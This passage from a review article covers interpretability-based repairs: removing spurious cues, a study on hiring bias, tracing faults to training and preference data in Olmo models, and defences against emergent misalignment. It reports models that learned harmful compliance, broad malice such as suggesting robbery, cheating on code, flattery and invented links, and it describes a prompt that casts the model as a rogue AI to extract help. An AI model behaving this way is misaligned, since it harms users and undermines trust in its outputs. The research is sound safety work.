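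Researchers have since adapted SHIFT into a benchmark for SAEs called Spurious Correlation Removal. They delete the SAE features associated with an unwanted cue and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, reports that its SAEs score consistently better than those trained the standard way on a model with 160 million parameters. The benchmark compares SAEs only with one another, so it doesn't measure whether they work better than ordinary methods.

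Two other papers from 2026 examine SHIFT's assumption that deleting a feature removes what its label describes. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked at features whose directions closely matched a known concept. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of them never became active when the concept was present, so deleting them would have done nothing. The share was 77% in a degraded SAE and 14% in a published SAE for GPT-2 small. SHIFT is partly protected against this problem because it selects features by their estimated effect on the classifier.

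In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same image models from different random seeds, paired features that pointed in similar directions, and deleted each feature of a pair separately. The two deletions had nearly the same effect in only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. If language models behave similarly, a developer who retrains an SAE can't reuse an old list of features to delete without testing it again.

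### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a repair on larger models and a more realistic task, deciding whether to interview job applicants. The resumes were identical except for signs of race or gender, such as the name, so any gap in interview rates had to come from those signs. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

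In simple tests, the warnings kept bias close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding Meta's company details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the bias in that setting, but adding the top-10% instruction brought it back. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even in 63 cases where changing the demographic signal had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

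For the repair, the researchers find a direction for race or gender much as they would for steering, and scale it to length 1 (call it u). They then find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along u, and move every activation to that midpoint:

new activation = old activation − (position along u − b) × u

Suppose the direction u is (0, 1) and the two groups average 6 and 2 along it, so b, the midpoint, is 4. The activations (1, 7) and (1, 3) both become (1, 4), which removes the difference along u from the input to later layers. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit at every layer and every token, for race and gender together.

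The intervention reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually below 1. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial scenarios, so the intervention had to generalize to real resumes. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Removing names, the obvious remedy, leaves such clues in place.

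The damage to other abilities varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. Deleting the directions instead of moving activations to the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

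This is good evidence that an internal repair can beat prompting, but the comparison has gaps. The main results average over the four warnings, whereas an employer would use only the best one if it could identify it, which may be hard because the bias also varied with the context. The experiment did not include fine-tuning, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that targeted training might fix some of the bias. They could test the repair only on models with public weights. They also cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, on smaller models, that cut racial bias by about half but generalised poorly to differently worded prompts. Behavioural testing with swapped names revealed the bias, so interpretability contributed only the repair.

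Studies from 2026 support the warning about realistic tests more than they support any single pattern of bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) also uses paired resumes and finds that racial bias changes direction between generations of models and depends on the prompt. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reports that scoring in favour of women is widespread across current models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on resumes adapted to Singapore, which left out names but included clues such as languages and hobbies. The models inferred ethnicity and gender from these clues and favoured Chinese and White men, and asking the models to explain their decisions may have made the bias worse.

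If a model's bias switched to favour the other group, that alone shouldn't stop the midpoint repair from working, because the repair moves both groups to the same place whichever one the model favours. But Karvonen and Marks built their directions from two racial groups and two genders, so an employer in Singapore would have to find and test new directions.

### Cues that nobody suspects

A developer often doesn't know which spurious cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in such cases. In datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes switched its answer to that class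 more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

When an image contained the tag, the faulty models' attribution maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, these maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the maps of normal models, which did not use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily have judged a sound model faulty. All the attribution methods failed on the blurred background, even for someone who knew to look for it.

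The hardest condition used only images without the cue. For three of the four attribution methods, the faulty model's maps of the hand X-rays were only weakly similar to the normal model's (0.35 to 0.39). A developer without a normal model for comparison can't see this difference.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some had been warned about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

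| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, maps and concept scores made people hesitate about the faulty model but not reject it. A warning without an explanation did not change the median response. Only participants with both a warning and concept scores rejected the model. Concept scores measure how much an output depends on a concept the user has chosen, so users can confirm that a model relies on stripes only if they think to test for stripes.

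These results don't rule out finding unknown cues by other means. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation reveal such cues, and argues that some may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues did not test a program like SpRAy, which compares heatmaps across a whole dataset. SpRAy also had an easier task than a person who sees only images without the cue, because the pictures it analysed contained the padding.

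Another approach, from Ross and colleagues, is to train a series of models, each penalised for relying on the features that earlier models relied on most. An expert then chooses among the models. On the digits with grey squares, the second model recovered normal accuracy without anyone having marked the squares. Some later models used the squares again, so the expert has to recognise which models don't.

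### Retraining the last layer

If a developer knows the cue and has some examples in which it is misleading, a much simpler method does very well. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replace only the final layer of a trained network, and train the new layer on a small set of examples in which the cue and the answer are unrelated. They test this on several datasets, including Waterbirds, where the task is to tell whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. Its training set has 3,498 pictures in one of the two usual combinations of bird and background, but only 56 in the rarest of the four combinations.

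The table gives accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO, one of the strongest existing methods, trains the whole network with extra weight on groups where it performs poorly, and requires a group label for every training example.

| Dataset and cue | Ordinary training, % | Group DRO, % | New last layer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA hair colour (gender) | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
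| MultiNLI sentence pairs (words such as "no") | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments toxicity (groups mentioned) | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

Retraining the last layer takes minutes on one graphics card, even with more than a million images. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped with the common cases. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can help the worst group but still leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

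A developer can use this method without examining the network, so it belongs among the ordinary baselines, but its inventors arrived at it by looking inside networks. They trained probes on the last layer's inputs and found that networks which seemed to depend on a spurious cue had usually learned the real one as well. A network trained on Waterbirds pictures in which background and bird always matched got only 38.4% of the worst group right, yet scored 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Kirichenko and colleagues say this finding inspired the method. The method therefore has as good a claim as any repair here to be an interpretability success, although its main advantage over Group DRO is that it needs less computation, and other researchers had already tried retraining final layers on rebalanced data.

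### Matching the repair to the data

When the spurious cue is known and balanced examples are available, there is therefore little reason to interpret each new model. SHIFT's results also support this, because the classifier trained on balanced biographies did better on the worst group than SHIFT.

When a developer has no balanced examples, the choice of method depends on whether they can edit the cue out of the data. Scrambling a grey square or deleting gendered words is easy and works about as well as repairing the model's internals. Race is harder to delete from a resume because it can show in a name, a college or a hobby, and a single direction in the activations may capture many of these clues. Karvonen and Marks's experiment is the best evidence that interpretability helps in this situation, though they have not compared their repair with fine-tuning.

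Most of the ordinary methods fail when the cue is unknown, because a developer can't collect balanced examples or edit the data without knowing what to balance or delete. A follow-up to Kirichenko's method gives extra weight to held-out examples that the model gets wrong, but there may be no such examples if the cue perfectly predicts the label in the training data. Interpretability would be most valuable for finding unknown cues, but there is the least evidence for this use. SpRAy found the aeroplane padding, while Adebayo's unwarned participants failed to reject faulty models. SHIFT could be tested in the same way, by planting a cue and giving the list of influential features to people who don't know what the cue is.

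## Experiments on tracing unwanted behaviour to training data

Many of a model's faults, including its reliance on spurious cues, come from its training data. If developers can find the examples responsible, they can delete or relabel them and retrain the model. In published experiments, this has worked well for one fault, a growing willingness to comply with harmful requests, and poorly for most others. Researchers have also used activations to discover unexpected behaviours that models learn from the data. But where they compared ways to fix these behaviours, simple text filters worked at least as well as methods that use the model's internals.

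### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for every example. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model. It gives the rate at which the loss (the error that training minimises) on a test example would change if one training example, z, counted slightly more:

influence of z on the test loss = − g(test) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

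Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of numbers showing how that loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and g(test) is the same gradient for the test example. H describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H estimates how far the weights would shift if z counted more heavily in training. A positive result means that this shift would increase the loss on the test example.

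In an invented example, a model has one weight, w, which it predicts as the delivery time for every parcel. Its loss is ½(w − actual time)². The training records are 10, 11, 9, 10 and 60 minutes, the last a typing error, so training sets w to their average, 20. A test delivery took 10 minutes. H is 1, g(test) is 20 − 10 = 10, and g for the mistyped record is 20 − 60 = −40, which gives an influence of +400. A correct record of 10 minutes has an influence of −100. Multiplying a record's influence by −1/5 estimates the effect of deleting it, since each of the five records counts for a fifth of the training loss. For the typing error, the estimate is that the test loss will fall by 80, but it actually falls by 50, to 0. The formula identifies the right record but overestimates the effect, because it assumes a small change and deleting one record in five is a large one. In a big neural network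 each example has less effect, but H is too large to compute exactly, so researchers have to approximate it.

Orgad and colleagues cite several uses of influence functions. In 2017 Koh and Liang used them to detect mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. A person can check the labels of the most influential examples first instead of checking them all. In 2025 Agia and colleagues applied influence functions to robot learning. Their method, CUPID, identifies human demonstrations that make the robot worse, and it achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Much of the data was therefore dispensable, but crediting the influence scores also requires a comparison with simpler selections, such as a random third of the demonstrations.

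Influence functions identify examples without explaining what the model learned from them, so they count as interpretability only on a fairly broad definition.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

After training a language model on a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations. Many then train it on a preference dataset, which pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The model may also learn other traits that the chosen responses share, such as greater length or more flattery.

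Few companies publish their preference data. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, releases its Olmo models with their data, training recipes and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has used these releases for two studies.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. For example, it complied with a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, but refused the same request without the word limit. Before DPO, it usually refused either way.

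The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterwards. They computed a direction for this fault from the earlier checkpoint's activations on the refusals and the compliant responses, using the same method as for a steering direction. The approach builds on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits that can also flag training data. The researchers then computed a direction for each of the 378,000 preference pairs from its chosen and rejected responses, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the fault's. In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful or explicit, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

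Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful responses by 63%, without worsening results on tests of mathematics, instruction following or needless refusal. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs cut harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and leaving out those from the four worst models cut harmful responses by 84%.

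Goodfire also tried two other rankings, one using a gradient-based approximation of influence and the other using a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The activation method did best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both of the others did better when they removed the fewest. The comparison favours the activation method somewhat, because its direction came from 150 examples of the exact fault, while GPT-5-mini was used mainly to detect toxicity. GPT-5-mini might have done better with instructions that described the formatting trick.

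The cost comparison is also incomplete. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge, but the $30 excludes the search for the 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers used each checkpoint to generate 100 responses to each of 8,000 candidates, both with and without the formatting instruction, and had GPT-5-mini score the results. That comes to 3.2 million responses, about four times as many as the judge processed, so a developer who doesn't already have the prompts might well pay more for the activation method. Even so, this is the fairest test against an ordinary alternative in Goodfire's work on training data.

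### Predicting the effects of preference data

The OLMo 2 method needs a model that has already been through DPO and a fault that somebody has noticed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training, what a preference dataset would teach a model, an approach Goodfire calls predictive data debugging. The dataset was Dolci, the 259,922 preference pairs that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. The researchers tested their predictions on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which they had fine-tuned on Dolci's example conversations.

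They trained an SAE on the model's activations and grouped features that tend to be active together. One of the 814 groups, for instance, covers Jewish and Christian scripture and worship. They then ran every preference pair through the model and sorted the pairs into 512 clusters according to which features were active in either response. The sorting ignores which response was the chosen one, so a cluster reflects a topic and not a preference. For each cluster and each feature group they computed:

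predicted shift = average of (chosen − rejected) inside the cluster − average of (chosen − rejected) outside it

where "chosen" and "rejected" stand for the share of the group's features that are active in each response. Suppose that in a cluster of dark fiction, 10% of the features for refusing are active in the chosen responses and 50% in the rejected ones, a difference of −40 points. If the difference elsewhere is −5 points, the predicted shift is −35 points, and DPO should make refusals rarer on such prompts. Subtracting the outside average removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. The researchers kept only shifts that had the same sign in both halves of the data. A language model then labelled the clusters so that a person could browse them.

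A second version starts from the prompts. It groups the features active in them, selects the preference pairs whose prompts express a group most strongly, and checks how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones. This can reveal a behaviour that the data encourages for only one kind of question.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training the model with DPO and measuring how much each feature group changed between responses sampled before and after training. The first version's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). The prompt-specific version had an R² of 0.58, which the researchers attribute partly to many prompt clusters being rare, often around 0.1% of the data. Goodfire's announcement includes only the 0.9 figure.

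An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the researchers measured the outcome with the same SAE that made the prediction, so the result does not meet the outside standard that Marks asks for. They also report no comparison with a simpler prediction method. Counting bold text, emojis and stock refusals in the chosen and rejected responses might predict many of the larger changes.

### Repairing the refusals

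The predictions pointed to a safety problem. Dolci contains many pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a chosen response that plays along with a prompt that sets up a fictional world without ethics, casts the model as a rogue AI and asks it to find a dealer in an unnamed substance.

Bhalla and colleagues tested two main repairs. The first deletes the 5% of pairs (about 13,000) in which the rejected response looks most like a refusal relative to the chosen one. The second, reward shaping, keeps all the pairs but adjusts the training target so that the model learns more from pairs whose chosen response refuses and less from pairs whose chosen response complies. The capability score in the table is the average accuracy on 17 tests, mostly of reasoning and mathematics.

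| Model and training | Harmful responses, % | Harmless requests answered, % | Capability, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B before DPO | 12.0 | 89.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 13.2 | 98.0 | 62.9 |
| DPO on filtered data | 5.8 | 93.2 | 63.3 |
| DPO with reward shaping | 1.4 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B before DPO | 9.0 | 90.0 | 58.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | 14.3 | 100.0 | 69.8 |
| DPO on filtered data | 5.1 | 97.6 | 68.8 |
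| DPO with reward shaping | 3.4 | 96.4 | 68.9 |

Filtering more than halved harmful responses in both models and kept nearly all of the capability that DPO had added. Both filtered models were also better on all three measures than they were before DPO. They refused a few more harmless requests than the models trained with ordinary DPO. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses further, but it made the smaller Olmo refuse almost a fifth of harmless requests. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a different preference dataset, filtering cut harmful responses from 19.7% to 5.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut them only from 21.7% to 15.6%.

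For the two smaller models, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best, which may make the repairs look more effective than they were. They tried only one filter setting on each of the larger models, where the gains were at least as big. Goodfire trained the ordinary DPO models itself by reproducing Ai2's training, so the table doesn't include the exact models that Ai2 released.

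The filter scores each response along a single direction, which the researchers computed from harmful and harmless prompts, and doesn't use the SAE. Once a developer knows that the data is training the model not to refuse, a text search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" in the rejected responses might find many of the same pairs. Bhalla and colleagues did not compare their filter with such a search, a language-model judge or the removal of random pairs. The results are therefore strong evidence that the pairs were harmful, but not that finding them required the model's activations.

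### The pond stories

The prompt-specific version also found a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen responses tell the story in vivid detail, while the rejected ones are polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories more enthusiastically. Ai2 observes that researchers already knew to test for harmful requests, but nobody had thought to test for requests like these.

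Three other findings matter more in practice. The model began to praise people for nonsensical physics questions, although standard tests of flattery showed little overall change. It became better at naming the benchmark that a description came from, which could make its test scores less trustworthy. When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, it gave many more links, most of them invented.

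The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each behaviour and tried to prevent the model from learning it. Lower numbers are better throughout, and the reward-shaping column shows results for the best setting.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filtered data | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond-story content, average score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (keywords), 3.91 (cluster) | – |
| Praise for physics questions, average score | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80 |
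| Benchmarks named correctly, % | 8 | 25 | 28 (cluster) | 23 |
| Invented links, total | 37 | 412 | 354 (text search) | 399 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it came from a simple text search that removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained web addresses. Neither filter stopped the pond stories. Bhalla and colleagues later found a much larger cluster of these stories in the example conversations from the earlier stage of training, so other fan fiction in the preference data may have been enough to trigger the behaviour.

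### Comparison with ordinary ways of checking data

The pond-story filter removed 0.3% of Dolci, or roughly 780 pairs. Someone reading 500 random pairs would expect to find one or two of them and might dismiss them as oddities. Grouping them makes the pattern obvious. A keyword filter can easily remove such pairs, but only after someone knows which words to look for, so the method's main advantage is in discovering the pattern.

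One could also look for patterns by having a language model describe how the chosen response differs from the rejected one in every pair, then grouping the descriptions. This would be affordable, since judging 378,000 pairs cost $500 in the OLMo 2 study. Goodfire argues that a language model would have to guess what the model being trained will learn from the data, whereas that model's own activations allow a direct measurement. This is plausible, but activations show which concepts a model represents, and training may still change it in other ways, as the weaker prompt-specific predictions suggest. Nobody can tell whether the language model would have found the fish until someone tries this method on Dolci.

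Another experiment suggests that finding the examples responsible for a behaviour often isn't enough to remove it. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* scored 25,000 of Olmo 3's example conversations for their likely contribution to various behaviours, using probes, a language-model judge and variants of Goodfire's activation method. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples often worked no better than removing examples at random. The paper tentatively attributes many behaviours to the process of training the model into an assistant, whatever the examples are about, rather than to a few bad examples. Refusal was the main exception. The experiment used example conversations rather than preference pairs, but its results match Goodfire's pattern of success with refusals and failure with most narrower habits.

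### Checking the claims

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It is building the techniques into Silico, its platform for designing models, and invites readers of its announcement to sign up, though it acknowledges in the same announcement that the repairs for invented links and physics flattery only partly worked. Ai2 also has an interest, because the study helps promote open releases.

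Outsiders can check the results themselves because Dolci, the Olmo checkpoints, the training recipes and the capability tests are all public. Goodfire has also put the clusters in an online viewer where anyone can read the pairs behind a prediction. A sceptic could delete the same number of pairs using a keyword search, repeat the training and compare the scores. *Where do LLM values come from*, a concurrent paper on a similar problem, calls the study a good example of predicting the effects of post-training but does not replicate it.

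No released model appears to have changed because of the findings. Goodfire's repaired models were experiments. In September 2026, Ai2 described the data changes as tests that Goodfire had run, not as a correction to Olmo 3 or Dolci.

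## Experiments on shaping training through a model's internals

Instead of deleting training examples, researchers can try to stop a model from learning something unwanted by changing its activations during training or by using a probe to choose which answers to reward. Both approaches have had large effects in experiments, but some methods that don't use the model's internals have had nearly as large an effect. Researchers also disagree about whether an internal signal still works as a detector after a model has been trained on it.

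### Emergent misalignment

Most of these experiments try to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the original rate of such answers at roughly 20%.

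In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training.

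To find out what the fine-tuning had changed, the researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared how active its features were on 44 test prompts before and after. Of 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They steered the original model with each one and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is active on the speech of morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get round a chatbot's rules by giving it a persona to play.

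The researchers tested whether the feature causes misalignment by adding and subtracting its direction. Adding it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, because incoherence could otherwise be mistaken for a reduction in misalignment. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text. A villain would give bad car advice, so strengthening the villain character helps the model fit the fine-tuning data and also brings out the villain's other behaviour.

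In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned model on just over a hundred examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well (0.5%), although on a broader set of tests some misbehaviour remained slightly above its level before the model became misaligned, even after further training. This repair doesn't use the toxic persona feature. The persona explanation makes it less surprising that so little good data is enough, but an engineer with a misbehaving model would probably try good data without it.

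The feature was more useful as an early warning. When 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity had already risen substantially, but the behavioural test still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, even though that model scored 0% for misalignment on the same test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was short.

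### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, proposed using one during training to keep a model from learning the corresponding trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues described and independently tested this procedure in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025).

The model answers a set of questions twice, once instructed to be evil and once instructed to be helpful. Another language model checks the answers, and the researchers keep only the questions on which both instructions worked. As with other steering directions, they then subtract the average activations on the helpful answers from the average on the evil ones, using a single layer. They add the resulting vector at that layer while fine-tuning the model on the suspect data, and remove it when training ends.

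Steering a model toward evil during training can keep the training from making it more evil, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that the model's position on a scale of evil is w + s, where w comes from its weights and s from steering, and that the model fits the training data best at 3. Without steering, training moves w from 0 to 3. If s = 3, the fit is already perfect, so w stays at 0, and the model returns to 0 when the steering stops. Steering away from evil during training would leave the model more evil afterward, because with s = −2 training would push w up to 5.

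Developers can also use the vector to flag training examples whose activations lie far along it. Goodfire built on this idea for OLMo 2.

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on four sets of subtly bad answers (about code, law, medicine and security) and then asked it general questions. They compared the persona vector with several methods that require no interpretability:

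- A drift penalty punishes the model for assigning different probabilities to words than the original model does.
- Inoculation prompting puts an instruction to be evil in the prompt during training and removes it afterwards.
- Mixing in safe data adds harmless conversations, equal to 5% of the dataset. A refined version picks conversations that a misaligned model finds much less probable than a sound one does.

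The first three columns of figures are averages over the four datasets. The third shows how often the model gave bad answers in the field it had trained on, and a high figure means the method did not stop it from learning its task. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which a smaller model attempted mathematics problems and reinforcement learning made its successful attempts more probable.

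| Training | Misaligned, % | Incoherent, % | Bad answers in trained field, % | Mathematics, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 90.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 38.3 |
| Drift penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 87.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 91.0 |
| Random safe data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 91.3 |
| Selected safe data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | – |

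The persona vector reduced misalignment the most and kept the model much more coherent than safe data did. It takes less than an hour to compute on one graphics processor. It also made the model worse at learning to give bad answers, which is hard to count as a drawback in itself but might be a sign that the vector hinders learning. There was no such sign on harmless fine-tuning tasks. The model scored 48.8% on reading questions in Faroese, against 41.6% with no defence, and it learned arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, which the drift penalty had entirely prevented.

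In reinforcement learning, though, training with the vector lowered the small model's mathematics score from 66.3% to 38.3%. When the vector was applied more weakly, the model scored 66.0% after training, so it had not improved. In this kind of training a model learns from its own attempts, and attempts made under the influence of an evil persona are presumably poor training data.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected safe data is the best defence overall. They devised this method themselves, and most of the scores come from single runs, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.0% means little. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a more serious doubt. It finds that mixing in good data can hide misalignment instead of removing it, so that the model behaves well on ordinary questions but misbehaves on prompts that resemble the bad training examples. The paper did not test persona vectors,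 so its results don't show whether they have the same weakness.

A later test of persona vectors was less encouraging. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data full of flattery or invented facts, which raised the corresponding trait to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering they tried, flattery fell to between 28% and 76%, depending on the model, while the invention of facts stayed at 70% or above. Steering barely affected general knowledge, as Chen and Arditi had also found, with MMLU scores moving by at most 2.1 points across the steering strengths tested.

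Steering also had a side effect on how often attacks succeeded. Training on invented facts had badly weakened Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, and steering restored them, cutting the attack success rate from 72.3% to 4.4%. In the Llama model, steering against flattery raised the rate slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. These are also single runs, but the large drop suggests that a vector meant for one trait can affect another trait more than the intended one. A developer who checked only MMLU would miss this.

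### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted direction during training instead of adding it. The researchers look for candidate directions using either an SAE or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A person interprets the candidates and chooses the ones that are irrelevant to the task. At every step of fine-tuning, the researchers set each activation's position along the chosen directions to zero, much as Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint in their hiring experiment. Strengthening the villain can no longer help the model fit the data, so the model has to learn to produce insecure code another way. After training, the model runs without this intervention.

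According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, this method cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method gives a better trade-off on both models, but argues that it needs a new SAE and human interpretation for every model. The tenfold result used principal components, so the method may not need an SAE, but it still needs human interpretation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* instead proposes stopping fine-tuning earlier, which requires neither an SAE nor human interpretation.

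Concept ablation is hard to rank against the other defences. Kaczér and colleagues left it out of their comparison, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that researchers have validated each existing method on at most two models.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on concept ablation, says only that it "seems to somewhat work". In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026), he argues that it should work in some cases because training tends to find the easiest way to a good score. If the model can score well without using the blocked direction, the block only has to be harder to get around than the alternative is to learn. If it can't, training will eventually get around the block. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so an alternative exists in that case. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future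 of AI* reports that removing a concept's direction from the training updates fails when the data requires that concept, because the model finds a new way to express it. The method is therefore limited to side effects of the data, as opposed to what the data mainly teaches.

### Getting the same effect from a prompt

Inoculation prompting uses the logic of the persona vector without looking inside the model. If the prompt already asks for evil answers, the model doesn't have to become evil to produce them. Bhalla and colleagues argue that both methods, along with data filtering and reward shaping, do the same thing mathematically. Under standard assumptions, the ideal result of training on a reward is:

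new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose the training data favours cheerful answers enough to make them four times as likely. If a prompt or a steering vector already makes them four times as likely during training, the weights have nothing left to learn about cheerfulness.

In one experiment, researchers planted five traits, including formality and overconfidence, in 5% of the data used to train Llama-3.1-8B. Steering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting all reduced the traits substantially. Filtering out individual words was less reliable for broad traits. The methods that used the model's internals had no clear general advantage over inoculation prompting.

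The prompt has had mixed results in other studies. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a single instruction to be malicious substantially reduced emergent misalignment in several settings. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a drop from about 20% to about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini, but also that suitably chosen prompts can bring back much of the bad behaviour. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, the prompt helped the 7-billion-parameter model far less than a 32-billion-parameter one. A developer with a large model and access only to its training data should probably start with the prompt. For small models, the persona vector has worked better so far.

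### Robustness to attacks

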